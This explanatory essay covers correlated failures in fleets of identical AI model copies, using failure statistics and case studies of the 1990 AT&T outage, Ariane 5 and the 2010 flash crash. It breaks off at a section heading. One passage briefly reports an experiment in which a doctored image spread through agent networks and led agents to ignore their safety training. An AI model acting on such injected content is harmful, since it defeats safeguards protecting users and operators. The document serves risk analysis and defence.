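# Correlated failures across many copies of one AI model acting at machine speed

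## What it means for many copies of one system to fail together

A large language model is a large file of numbers, called weights, plus a program that uses those numbers to continue a text. Training the weights is expensive but copying them costs almost nothing, so a company that has trained a model once can run it in thousands or millions of separate sessions, each answering a different user or working on a different task. Each session is a copy, or instance, of the model, and all the copies one operator runs make up a fleet.

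Every copy in a fleet has the same weights, so a flaw in the weights is in every copy, and an event that triggers it in one may trigger it in a great many others. Engineers know this from older machines as common-mode failure, in which several components fail at once because they share a flaw or a dependency. The problem is larger in scale in AI fleets. They also act at machine speed, so much of the harm comes before a person can notice and respond.

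Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, a rough estimate published in October 2025, puts the number at 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. It starts from the roughly 19 trillion tokens (word fragments) that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably produced in a day. Dividing that by 240,000 tokens, the approximate equivalent of a person's thinking in a working day, gives 80 million workers. Dividing instead by the tokens that GPT-5 needed for a day's worth of software tasks gives between 2.4 and 24 million. Only the order of magnitude deserves much trust, and a "worker" here is a quantity of work, so the number of sessions open at one moment could be quite different. Still, it is fair to say that one company could run millions of copies more than a year ago.

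### Where the worry about monoculture comes from

One pathogen can destroy a whole field if every plant in it is the same variety. Writers on computer security long ago applied this analogy to networks in which every machine runs the same software. For AI, the academic discussion usually starts from *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021), which treats the problem formally. Monoculture here means that many users or systems rely on the same model or component.

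Kleinberg and Raghavan's own result is stranger than the crop analogy because a shared algorithm can lead to worse hires without malfunctioning. In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool, and they hire in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or with an algorithm that is available to both firms and more accurate than either evaluator. If both use the algorithm, they get the same ranking, and the firm that hires second takes the next name on it. Its own evaluator would have given it an independent ranking of the remaining candidates. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove, under two conditions on how the rankings behave, that for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will rationally adopt, even though their combined hires will be worse than if both had used their own evaluators.

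How much this matters in practice is open to dispute. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to be a serious risk to overall welfare. But both papers study ordinary conditions. Neither result rules out the older worry about a fleet of copies, which is that in extraordinary conditions everyone who relies on the algorithm will be wrong at the same time.

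*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea of correlated failure to agents, which are programs built around a model that take actions such as running code or placing orders. Few companies can afford to train a leading model, so a small number of similar models will probably power many agents, which will then share the same biases and security holes. Hammond and colleagues add that networks of agents can be larger, faster and more densely connected than the networks of people they replace. The argument is based on industry trends and does not establish how often such agents fail together.

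### Why copies share flaws and why they still differ

Besides weights, the copies in a fleet usually share the instructions the operator puts at the start of every session, and tools such as a search engine or a payment system. A mistake in any of these reaches every copy. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented but plausible example. A bank uses five fraud-detection agents, each with its own specialty but all adjusted from the same base model. Fraudsters discover a turn of phrase that the base model misreads. All five agents pass the transactions, and the system reports high confidence because they agree. Switching some agents to another company's model would help less than one might hope, since different models often have overlapping training data and can make the same errors.

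Copies of one model do not behave identically, most obviously because they get different inputs, such as a tax form in one session and a recipe in the next. Sampling also makes them differ. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the program draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can get different answers.

Copies of a model can give different answers to the same prompt even with the randomness turned off. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 study by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this to rounding. A computer rounds after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The order depends on how many requests the server is handling together, and occasionally the small difference changes which of two almost equally probable tokens the model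 picks. The company asked one open model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, always taking the most probable token, and got 80 different texts. All were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the company kept the order of the additions constant, all 1,000 texts were the same.

The date was correct. If the model's weights had encoded a wrong one, a thousand copies would have repeated it in eighty different wordings, and a reader who compared a few of them might have mistaken the variety for independent confirmation.

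An error can come from something the copies share or from chance. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) makes this distinction for several models trained on one dataset. If the data happen to include nobody from some small group of well-qualified applicants, every model may reject the same qualified person, and retraining on the same data will not help much. If the error instead comes from random choices within the training procedure, retraining may well correct it. Copies of a single finished model are a more extreme case because they share even those random choices, so only sampling, rounding and inputs can make them behave differently.

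### Three routes to joint failure

The simplest way for many copies to fail together is for one trigger to hit a flaw they all have. A trigger is the input, date, update or outside event that turns a dormant flaw into a failure. For example, a batch of alarm clocks that cannot adjust to summer time will all ring an hour late on the same spring morning, even though the clocks have no contact with one another. Reid and colleagues make the same point about agents built on one model. They note that the weakness comes from how someone specified the system, so it is there before the agents exchange any messages. Cutting the links between copies therefore does not prevent this kind of failure. An uneventful record is also weak evidence of safety, since a copy can handle a million ordinary inputs correctly and still have the flaw.

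In contagion, by contrast, the failure passes from one copy to the next. Agents that read each other's messages can pass on instructions as well as information. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Gu and colleagues with networks of up to a million agents, in which one doctored image spread through routine exchanges and led agent after agent to ignore its safety training. The number of steps needed to reach the whole network grew only with the logarithm of its size. For instance, if the number of affected agents doubles at each step, it reaches about a thousand after ten steps and about a million after twenty.

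Errors can also spread without an attacker. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, working from the previous version each time. After each rewrite, they asked it ten factual questions about the article. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Errors can spread between systems that aren't identical, but they spread more easily between identical copies, because a text that misleads one copy will probably mislead the next.

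The last way copies can fail together is through a shared bottleneck, a limited resource that many of them need at once. When everyone in a stadium tries to phone home after a match, hardly anyone gets through, even though every phone works. In an AI fleet, the scarce resource may be a server or the human operators. Suppose each copy follows the sensible rule of stopping to ask an operator when it is unsure, and ten operators can each handle twenty requests an hour. If a thousand copies become unsure in the same minute, the last of them waits five hours. Each copy has done what its designers wanted, so the fault lies in the staffing or in an assumption that requests would arrive one by one.

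A real incident can involve more than one route. A trigger may stop a large part of a fleet, after which all the stopped copies request help and the bottleneck causes most of the damage. Identifying the route a failure took is still useful because the remedies are very different. Separating the copies slows contagion, while spare capacity relieves a bottleneck. The remedy for a flaw that is present everywhere is to find it or to avoid using the same component everywhere.

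### What correlation does to the number of failures

Suppose a fleet has N copies, and on a given occasion each fails with probability p. The expected number of failures is Np, whatever the copies have in common. But the spread around that average depends on the failure correlation, r, which is zero when copies fail independently and one when they always fail together.

The derivation takes only a few lines. Count a copy as 1 if it fails and 0 if it does not. Each copy then has variance p(1 − p), and by the definition of correlation each pair of different copies has covariance r·p(1 − p). The variance of the total is the sum of the N separate variances plus the covariances of all N(N − 1) ordered pairs:

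Variance = Np(1 − p) + N(N − 1)·r·p(1 − p) = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

Statisticians call the term in square brackets the design effect, and use it for surveys that question people in clusters, such as households, where one person's answer partly predicts the next. Even a small r can have a large effect when there are many copies, because the formula multiplies it by the number of ordered pairs, and a million copies form almost a trillion of them.

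If N = 1,000,000 and p = 0.001, an average of 1,000 copies fail. The table gives the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) for several values of r. Its last column gives the effective number of independent copies, which is explained below.

| Failure correlation r | Design effect | Mean failures | Standard deviation | Effective number of copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 32 | 1,000,000 |
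| 0.001 | 1,001 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 999 |
| 0.01 | 10,001 | 1,000 | 3,160 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 100,001 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 31,600 | 1 |

If the copies fail independently, the operator can plan for 1,000 failures and will practically never see 1,200. At r = 0.01, which would be hard to notice by watching two copies side by side, the standard deviation is about three times the mean. Because the number of failures cannot fall below zero, a spread that wide means few failures on most occasions and a very large number on rare ones.

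The variance alone does not determine how bad the failures can be. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) uses a very simple model of correlation: with probability r all the agents have the same outcome, and otherwise they act independently. If the million copies follow this model with r = 0.01, then on 99% of occasions about 1,000 of them fail, give or take 32. On the other 1%, all the copies have the same outcome. Usually none of them fails, but one time in a thousand they all do. Total failure therefore happens about once in 100,000 occasions, and an operator who had logged 10,000 occasions would have about a 90% chance of never having seen it.

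*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fits a smoother model, the beta-binomial, to repeated runs of a language model. In this model, the failure probability varies from one occasion to the next, and the copies fail independently given that probability. With the same p and r, the million copies would have no failures on about 40% of occasions and more than 10,000 on roughly one occasion in forty. Total failure would practically never happen. The two models have the same mean and variance but call for quite different precautions. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) similarly argues that the benefit of adding agents to a majority vote depends on the whole pattern of correlation, not just on r.

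For the effective number of copies, ask how many independent copies would give an average as steady as the one the fleet gives. The proportion of failures among M independent copies has variance p(1 − p)/M. Among N correlated copies it has variance p(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]/N. Setting the two equal gives

M = N / [1 + (N − 1)r]

As N grows, the 1 in the denominator matters less and M approaches 1/r. M can never exceed 1/r, because Nr would have to be larger than 1 + (N − 1)r, which would require r to be larger than 1. At r = 0.01, a million copies are equivalent to about 100 independent ones, and so are a billion.

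Correlated failure matters most when an operator runs several copies of a model on the same problem and treats their agreement as a check. Yu and colleagues had a small open model answer each of a set of school mathematics problems 32 times. The correlation between runs was about 0.59, which made the 32 runs equivalent to 1.67 independent ones. A majority vote was right 81.9% of the time, whereas with independent runs it would have been right almost always. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, asked seven open models to judge each item of a benchmark ten times. On the half with balanced answers, they found correlations between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten judgments carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. The formula for these equivalents is crude here because it distinguishes only right from wrong, and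 *Cognitive Cells* (2026) treats it as the simplest null model. On an open-ended question, the wrong answers may scatter, and the right one can win with well under half the votes.

The table should not use these high figures directly, because they come from fairly small models and, more importantly, every run in a group had the same question. The copies in a commercial fleet mostly have different questions, and on a normal day the correlation between their failures may be close to zero. It rises when one trigger reaches all of them. So r depends on both the model and its circumstances, and a value that an operator measured on quiet days may be a poor estimate of r when a shared trigger occurs.

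### The race between spread and response

Time to intervene is the time between the first sign of a failure and the point after which stopping it no longer prevents most of the harm. In that time, people have to detect that something is wrong, diagnose it, decide what to do and act. If these steps together take longer than that, even a sound response comes too late.

Suppose a contagious failure starts in one copy out of a million and the number of affected copies doubles every minute. After ten minutes it has reached about 1,000 copies, or 0.1% of the fleet, and a monitoring screen may show nothing unusual. It reaches about 33,000 copies after fifteen minutes and all of them after twenty. A team that completes the four steps in fifteen minutes saves 97% of the fleet. If it takes five minutes longer, it saves none, and response times in real incidents vary by far more than that.

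A common trigger may make all the copies fail in the same second, with no gradual start. It then matters how quickly each failed copy does damage. A copy that stops working delays its user, and people can often fix the problem an hour later, but a copy that keeps sending payments or deleting files does more harm every second. With a shared bottleneck, the queue is a fairly clear sign of the problem, but the people who should diagnose it may be busy dealing with the queue.

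Each of the four steps is difficult in its own way when the failing parts are copies of one model. Detection is harder because the usual warning sign, disagreement between parts of a system, may never appear. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* explains that in a monoculture a systemic failure "presents as successful corroboration", because every agent reaches the same conclusion with high confidence and the system seems to the operator to be working. Unanimity on a strange or ambiguous case should raise suspicion, but few people react that way.

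Diagnosis can be slow because one cause may produce many different symptoms. Reid and colleagues imagine a manufacturer whose forecasting agent misreads "10.5K" on a bar chart as "105K". Other agents then order materials for ten times the real demand, rearrange the factory and book a fleet of trucks. A manager sees odd purchases, shifts and freight contracts, and has to trace them back to one misread number. Reid and colleagues propose that companies rehearse this by planting such an error in a simulation, showing a manager the resulting plans, and measuring the "time to discovery".

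Deciding to stop a fleet is hard because stopping it harms everyone who depends on it. The person with the authority to do so will want to be sure first, which takes time. Carrying out the decision can also be slow if the order has to reach many machines or if the stopped copies need attention one by one. Faster agents leave less time to intervene, but they don't help people decide any faster. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, records the fear that agents will coordinate and exploit weaknesses faster than humans can intervene.

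## Identical telephone switches in 1990 and identical rocket computers in 1996

On the afternoon of 15 January 1990, about half the calls on AT&T's long-distance network stopped going through. The network carried roughly two-thirds of US long-distance traffic, and engineers needed nine hours to restore normal service. The cause was one small error in a program that AT&T had loaded into its telephone switches a month earlier. Each switch that recovered from the error could trigger it in others.

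### How one recovery caused the next failure

AT&T's network depended on 114 large computers, called 4ESS switches, in different parts of the country. Each could handle up to 700,000 calls an hour, according to *All Circuits are Busy Now* (Burke, 1995). The switches exchanged messages about calls over a separate signalling network. They also used it to report when one of them was in trouble, so that the others could route calls around it. This had worked well. Earlier outages had all been local or regional, according to a question-and-answer sheet for AT&T's staff reproduced in a mailing-list thread (Tamkin, Donaldson and colleagues, 1990).

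The most useful account of the failure comes from Larry Seese, AT&T's director of technology development, whose explanation Neumann (1990), in *Cause of AT&T network failure*, passed on to a mailing list about computer risks. It began with a minor fault in a piece of equipment attached to the New York switch. As its program required, the switch stopped taking new calls, signalled the other switches to send it none, and reset itself, which took four to six seconds. (Burke has a different beginning, in which a self-test showed that the switch was close to its load limit. The two accounts agree on what came next.)

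Under the old program, a switch that had recovered notified its neighbours, and they double-checked. The December update was meant to speed this up. A neighbour now treated the first call message from New York as the sign that New York was back, and began to update its records. If a second message arrived within about a hundredth of a second, before the update was complete, the program damaged its own data. The neighbour's error-checking software detected the damage and reset the switch. A few seconds later that switch was working again and sending out its own backlog of calls, which triggered the same fault in other switches.

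Burke traces the error to a single "break" instruction in the C programming language. The programmer apparently expected it to end one small clause, but in C it ends the whole surrounding block. As a result, the program skipped the lines that prepared it to handle the message and then overwrote data it needed. AT&T had tested the update thoroughly, and it had run through the busy Christmas season without trouble.

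According to Sterling's *Crashing The System*, the New York switch's recovery first took down switches in Atlanta, St. Louis and Detroit, and within about ten minutes the chain reaction had crippled the network. Each switch that went down shifted its calls to the rest. Their messages then came closer together, making it more likely that two would arrive within a hundredth of a second and trigger the fault.

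### How engineers stopped it, and what it cost

The engineers' standard remedies failed. Restarting a switch did not help because the switches were already restarting themselves every few seconds. *Computer Failure Disrupts A.T.&T. Long Distance*, published in the New York Times the next day, reported that the engineers had traced the trouble to the new software by late afternoon. But the override that stabilized the network came at about 10 p.m., according to AT&T's bulletin to employees. Seese says the remedy was to reduce the number of signalling messages. Sterling adds that engineers did this by cutting out the backup signalling links, which roughly halved the messages from recovering switches. The last switch was clear by 11:30 p.m., and on Tuesday AT&T began to replace the program with an earlier version.

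The network recovered while the error was still in it because falling traffic reduced the number of failures each recovering switch caused. Failures multiply if each recovery causes more than one further failure on average, and die out if it causes fewer. New York's recovery had caused three. But the error needed two messages close together, and when messages arrive at random, half as many messages produce only about a quarter as many close pairs, so the average fell steeply as traffic fell. Traffic also drops late in the evening, and Burke gives lower loads as the reason the network could settle at 11:30, so the engineers' work may be only part of the reason it recovered.

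The fault spread within ten minutes, far too quickly for anyone to diagnose it first. But most of the harm came later, because calls continued to fail for hours. If they failed at a steady rate, a fix before about seven in the evening would have prevented more than half the losses.

AT&T counted 148 million call attempts that day, of which 83 million succeeded and 65 million failed. Burke gives 50 million blocked calls and Sterling 70 million. None of these figures is a count of lost conversations. A caller who dialled five times on 15 January counted five times, and 25 to 30 million of about 110 million attempts failed even on an ordinary business day, for example because the line was busy. About as many calls succeeded that day as on an ordinary business day, so many callers probably got through eventually. Others gave up, including a telemarketing company in Omaha that sent about 800 people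 home early (Sims, 1990, *A.T.&T. Pinpoints Cause of Phone Disruption*).

### A rocket whose backup failed first

The first flight of Ariane 5, a new European rocket, took place on 4 June 1996 and lasted about 40 seconds. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996) gives the findings of the official inquiry board. The rocket measured its position and movement with an inertial reference system, a computer with its own gyroscopes and accelerometers. It carried two of these, with identical hardware and software. One was active, and the other ran alongside it so that the main computer could switch to it immediately if the active unit failed.

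Both units ran a routine from the older Ariane 4 that aligned the sensors before launch. It had no purpose after lift-off but kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. On Ariane 4, the extra running time let the ground crew resume a countdown that had stopped in its last seconds, without repeating an alignment that took 45 minutes or more. The crew had used it once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need it.

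One number in this routine, the horizontal bias, depended on the rocket's horizontal speed. The program calculated it as a 64-bit floating-point number and then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot be larger than 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, and about 36.7 seconds after the start of the flight sequence, the horizontal bias became too large to convert.

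The engineers had looked for this kind of error and identified seven variables whose conversion could overflow. They protected four and left the other three unprotected because they wanted to limit the computer's workload to 80% and believed those values would stay well within range. The board found no sign that anyone had checked this belief against trajectory data. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification.

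The specification required a unit to report any such error and shut down its processor. The backup shut down first, and the active unit followed in the next 72-millisecond data cycle. The main computer now had nothing to switch to, and it read the active unit's error report as flight data. It swung the nozzles as far as they would go, and the rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel. The force of the air tore off the boosters, which triggered the self-destruct system. All this took a little over two seconds. The alignment routine was due to end about eight seconds later.

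The backup failed first, but both units were measuring the same motion and doing the same arithmetic, so neither could have lasted much longer than the other. The board called them "two still healthy critical units of equipment" and said they could have continued to supply their best estimates of the rocket's attitude. It also thought that a ground test with simulated acceleration signals for Ariane 5's trajectory would have exposed the problem. The engineers had simulated the complete flight many times, but with software in place of the two units.

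### What passed between the machines

The telephone failure spread from switch to switch through messages. Atlanta's switch would not have failed without the messages it received from New York. AT&T could therefore try to interrupt the spread, and many switches escaped at first because each received different messages at different moments.

The same faster trajectory caused the overflow in both of the rocket's units, and nothing passed between them. People on the ground could not have done anything useful in two seconds, and a unit that had shut down could not work out the rocket's attitude again in flight.

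In both systems, the protective rule caused much of the damage. A switch with damaged data reset itself to avoid spreading the problem, and a reference unit with an unexpected error shut down so that the other could take over. This is sensible if only one machine has the fault. The Ariane board blames a habit of planning only for random hardware failures, which usually affect one machine at a time. When every machine has the fault, the same rule takes working machines out of service. The Los Angeles Times' *AT&T Reaches Out to Public and Apologizes for Breakdown* (1990) reported that AT&T's chairman said the error seemed to be in a feature meant to add redundancy. Automatic recovery also spread a fault through Microsoft's cloud in 2012.

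### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers, including those at the nuclear agency IAEA, usually say "common-cause failures" instead of "common-mode failures". According to Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, nuclear engineers have had guidelines for modelling these failures since 1975. They matter because so much safety engineering relies on backup parts. Zio (2025) warns that highly redundant modern systems still fail because of dependent failures, and that an analysis that omits them grossly underestimates the risk.

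The simplest way to include them is the beta-factor model. Let p be the probability that a unit fails on a given demand, and let b be the fraction of its failures that come from a shared cause. As PTC's *Beta Factor Model* explains, the model assumes that the shared cause makes every unit in the group fail at once. A unit therefore fails together with all the others with probability bp, and by itself with probability (1 − b)p. A pair is lost if the shared cause occurs or if both units happen to fail separately:

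P(both fail) ≈ bp + [(1 − b)p]²

Suppose p = 0.001. If the units are independent, b is zero and both fail together once in a million demands. If b = 0.1, the first term is 0.0001 and the second is less than 0.000001, so both fail together about once in ten thousand demands. That is about a hundred times as often as in the first case, even though nine-tenths of each unit's failures are still independent.

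| Shared fraction b | Both of two units fail | All of three units fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

A third unit hardly helps once b reaches 0.1, because the risk cannot fall below bp however many units are added. The fleet calculation had a similar limit, where a million copies were equivalent to at most 1/r independent ones. When failures are rare, b and r are nearly equal. The correlation between two units is [P(both fail) − p²] / [p(1 − p)], which for small p is close to bp/p, or b.

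The model is crude for large groups, since a real shared cause may hit three machines out of ten. More detailed models give separate probabilities for two, three or more machines failing together, but they need more data. Engineers often estimate b by scoring a system against a checklist about its design and operation. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) adapts the approach to software in digital control systems.

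Software is hard to describe with a single b because b varies so much between faults. It would have been close to zero for a burnt-out chip in one of Ariane's reference units, but it was 1 for the overflow. The overall b for such a pair is roughly the fraction of a unit's failures that come from software, so it rises as the hardware improves. Physical testing is little help in estimating it. The units were tested under tougher environmental conditions than Ariane 5 required, but heat and vibration would not have revealed the overflow.

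### Why a copy is a poor backup for itself

Each AT&T switch also had a duplicate of the processor that handled signalling messages, and the duplicate took over when the first processor reset itself. In Burke's account, another pair of closely spaced messages then made the duplicate fail in the same way. The duplicate would have been a good backup for a broken circuit board, but not for a software fault, because it ran the same program.

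A backup running identical software can help when an error depends on chance. The duplicate processor in the telephone switch failed only after receiving its own unlucky pair of messages, which might not have happened when traffic was light. Ariane's backup unit received the same motion as the active one, so the same error was bound to disable both. Copies of a language model fall between these cases, because sampling varies their answers but not enough to make them independent.

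A backup with different software should do better, although separately written programs also share some mistakes. The telephone failure is probably not an example of such a backup working, although Sterling writes that only 80 of the 114 switches had the new signalling system and that the 34 older ones saved the network from complete collapse. Seese said that AT&T had loaded the faulty code into all 114, and the company's staff sheet describes the failure as the first to affect every switch. These statements are closer to the event and probably right. If so, calls got through because the switches worked between resets.

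Callers could avoid AT&T's program by dialing an access code that placed the call through a competitor such as MCI or Sprint. For the first hours AT&T's operators refused to give out the codes, which the chairman later admitted had made things worse. Different companies may still share the same faulty software, though. In July 1991, Sterling reports, telephone failures hit Washington, Pittsburgh, Los Angeles and San Francisco. The local companies, Bell Atlantic and Pacific Bell, had bought software from the same supplier, and the software contained a single mistyped character.

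## Trading programs faster than their operators: the flash crash of 2010 and Knight Capital in 2012

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by more than 5% within minutes, on top of an earlier decline, and then recovered almost as fast. This soon became known as the flash crash. The trading programs behind it moved together even though they came from many firms and followed different rules, unlike AT&T's switches, which all ran the same program, as did the two reference units on Ariane 5.

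The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures markets, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading, investigated the flash crash and published their final joint report on 30 September 2010. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote the report at length in *The Flash Crash* and add their own study of the trades in the futures market where, according to the regulators, the trouble began.

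### An order to sell 75,000 contracts

Markets were already uneasy that day because of the Greek debt crisis. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The fund company was selling the contracts to insure shares it owned, since a seller of E-minis gains when the market falls.

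The program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, with no minimum price or time limit on how fast it could finish. Tying sales to volume is reasonable in a normal market, because high volume usually means plenty of buyers. At the average volume of the three previous days, the program would have taken more than two hours to complete the order. But volume rose so steeply that it finished in about 19 minutes, judging by the times in the regulators' first report, the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

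Some of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell rapidly all day and hold few contracts at a time. Kirilenko and colleagues counted 16 such accounts among more than 15,000, and they had done about a third of all E-mini trading on the previous three days. About 190 other accounts, the market makers, followed a similar strategy but traded far less often. The two groups together never held more than 6,000 contracts. The order was more than twelve times that size, so most of it had to end up with other buyers.

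### How the selling fed on itself

The sell program and the traders around it formed a loop:

1. The program sold contracts, and fast traders bought some of them.
2. The fast traders soon held as much as they were willing to hold, so they sold again, often to one another. Every resale added to the volume.
3. The program's target was a share of volume, so it now sold faster.
4. The price fell, and some buyers withdrew. With fewer buyers left, each further sale pushed the price down more.
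5. Other traders bought the cheap E-minis and sold the matching shares, which carried the fall into the stock market.

Kyle's lecture slides, *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* (2014), describe the second and third steps as a game of hot potato that sped up the sell program. The exchange's figures fit this. CME Group's *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010) gives the number of E-minis traded in each five-minute period, and the last column of the table shows 9% of that number.

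| Time (p.m.) | Contracts traded | 9% of that number |
|---|---|---|
| 2:30 to 2:35 | 73,880 | 6,600 |
| 2:35 to 2:40 | 161,723 | 14,600 |
| 2:40 to 2:45 | 247,653 | 22,300 |
| 2:45 to 2:50 | 276,094 | 24,800 |

How far could such a loop run by itself? A very simple calculation gives an idea. Let B be the number of contracts that others trade in a minute for their own reasons, and suppose that each contract the program sells changes hands k times within the minute before someone keeps it. If the program sells s contracts, the minute's volume is B + ks, and in the next minute the program sells

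0.09(B + ks)

So each contract sold adds 0.09k contracts to the next minute's sales. If k is 5, sales settle at about 0.16B a minute. If k is 10, they settle at 0.9B, more than five times as much. If k is above about 11, they grow every minute until the order is complete. The AT&T failure had the same kind of threshold. The real market was messier, because many people traded more that afternoon simply because prices were falling.

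By 2:45:28, the sell program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained in the market, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. At its pace over the previous five minutes, the program alone could have used up those orders in about 14 seconds. High-frequency traders had also just sold about 2,000 contracts that they had bought earlier.

### Five seconds without trades

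At that moment the exchange's computers stopped E-mini trading under a rule called stop logic, which was there to deal with stop-loss orders. These are standing instructions to sell if the price falls to some level, and when many investors have left them, one sale can set off the next. If a trade would start a chain of these orders that took the price more than six index points away, the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. During a pause, traders could still place, change or cancel orders, and an auction then set a single price for reopening.

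Trading resumed at 2:45:33, and the price steadied and began to rise. By 3:08 it was nearly back to its level before the drop.

The pause helped even though five seconds was too short for anyone to work out what was going wrong. It kept sellers from running through the few remaining buy orders and gave new buyers time to arrive. The cause was still present. The fund company's program kept selling and sold its remaining 40,000 or so contracts by about 2:51, while the price was rising.

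The E-mini reached its low for the day in the same second that the pause began, which makes it less likely that the timing of the recovery was a coincidence. But one recovery can't prove that the pause caused it, and buyers may have been about to step in anyway because E-minis had become so cheap. A 10% fall in the Dow Jones index would have triggered a general market halt, but the Dow fell only about 9%.

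### Shares at one cent

The five-second pause covered one contract, the E-mini, on one exchange, whereas shares trade on many exchanges. The New York Stock Exchange had its own rule for slowing trading in a share whose price was moving too fast, and applied it to Accenture, a consulting company, at 2:46:10. Orders to sell Accenture then went to other exchanges, some of which had hardly any buyers, and at 2:47:54 somebody sold Accenture shares for one cent each. By then the E-mini had been recovering for more than two minutes.

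There was a buyer at one cent because market makers had to offer both a buying and a selling price at all times, and firms that did not really want to trade would comply by offering prices so bad that they expected no one to take them. On 6 May, programs took them because many investors had left stop-loss orders that turned into instructions to sell at any price, and once the serious buyers were gone, the best price left was a cent.

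Between 2:40 and 3:00, traders carried out more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. But about 86% of securities never fell as much as 10% below their 2:40 price, according to the CFTC and SEC. The exchanges later cancelled the trades that were more than 60% away from the 2:40 price, so the investor who had sold for a cent got the shares back, but one who had sold at half price did not.

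The regulators' first report did not settle whether the New York Stock Exchange's brake on trading had made things worse. Some people thought it had driven orders to places with no buyers, while others thought it had given buyers time to gather. The first view is at least plausible, and AT&T's failing switches had shifted their calls to other switches in much the same way.

### The dispute over the cause

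The final joint report treated the fund company's order as the main event, and good evidence supports that. The order produced the largest one-day net change in any trader's E-mini position since the start of the year. Kirilenko and colleagues also found that during the fall, long-term sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought, very close to the 35,000 that the program sold in the same minutes. Without the program's sales, long-term buying and selling might have roughly balanced.

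On the other hand, the same trader and others had carried out hedges of similar size before without a crash, and more than half of this order went through while the price was recovering. WatersTechnology's *Sharing the Flash Crash Pain* describes an industry conference where most participants doubted that one order could explain the day, and then blamed one another. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the program only posted offers for buyers to accept. But Menkveld and Yueshen, who studied the order itself, found that half of the orders the program placed were market orders, which sell immediately at the best price available.

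Kirilenko and colleagues measured, second by second, how each group's holdings moved with the price. During the fall, this relation changed significantly for the market makers but hardly at all for the high-frequency traders, whom many people suspected of causing the crash. An earlier version of the study, by Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011), also called *The Flash Crash*, had concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but did make it worse.

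Both findings can be true. On ordinary days, high-frequency traders did 34% of all selling into standing buy orders, but 55% of the selling that took the last buy orders at a price just before it fell. This has very little effect on the market when hundreds of contracts are waiting at each price. When almost no buyers are left, the same behaviour can push the price down a long way, so a program can become dangerous without changing if the market around it changes.

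CME Group, which runs the exchange where E-minis trade, wrote four days after the crash that it saw no support for the idea that trading programs in its own market had caused it. It blamed the differing rules of the stock exchanges, an explanation it had an obvious interest in giving. That explanation works well for the one-cent trades but not for the first part of the fall, because CME Group's own charts show E-minis falling slightly ahead of the main fund that tracks the same index.

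Five years later, the authorities accused Navinder Singh Sarao, a British trader, of using a program to place large sell orders that he meant to cancel, which made it look as if many people wanted to sell. According to the complaint, summarised in CFTC's *Release Number 7156-15* (2015), he ran the program for more than two hours just before the plunge on 6 May, with close to $200 million of such orders. In 2016 he admitted manipulating the E-mini on at least 12 days, including 6 May, as CFTC's *Release Number 7480-16* (2016) reports. In 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

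The CFTC alleged only that Sarao contributed to the conditions for the crash. He tried to manipulate the E-mini tens of thousands of times over five years, and almost all of those attempts passed without a crash. BloombergQuint's *Flash Crash Trader’s 10-Year Spoofing Saga Gets Hollywood Ending* calls the size of his part a subject of considerable debate. The fund company's order still seems the most likely trigger, but it probably caused a crash only because the market was already short of buyers. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, took a similar view when the joint report came out, writing in *Crash Cart* (2010) that "there was no one culprit".

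### Why different programs moved together

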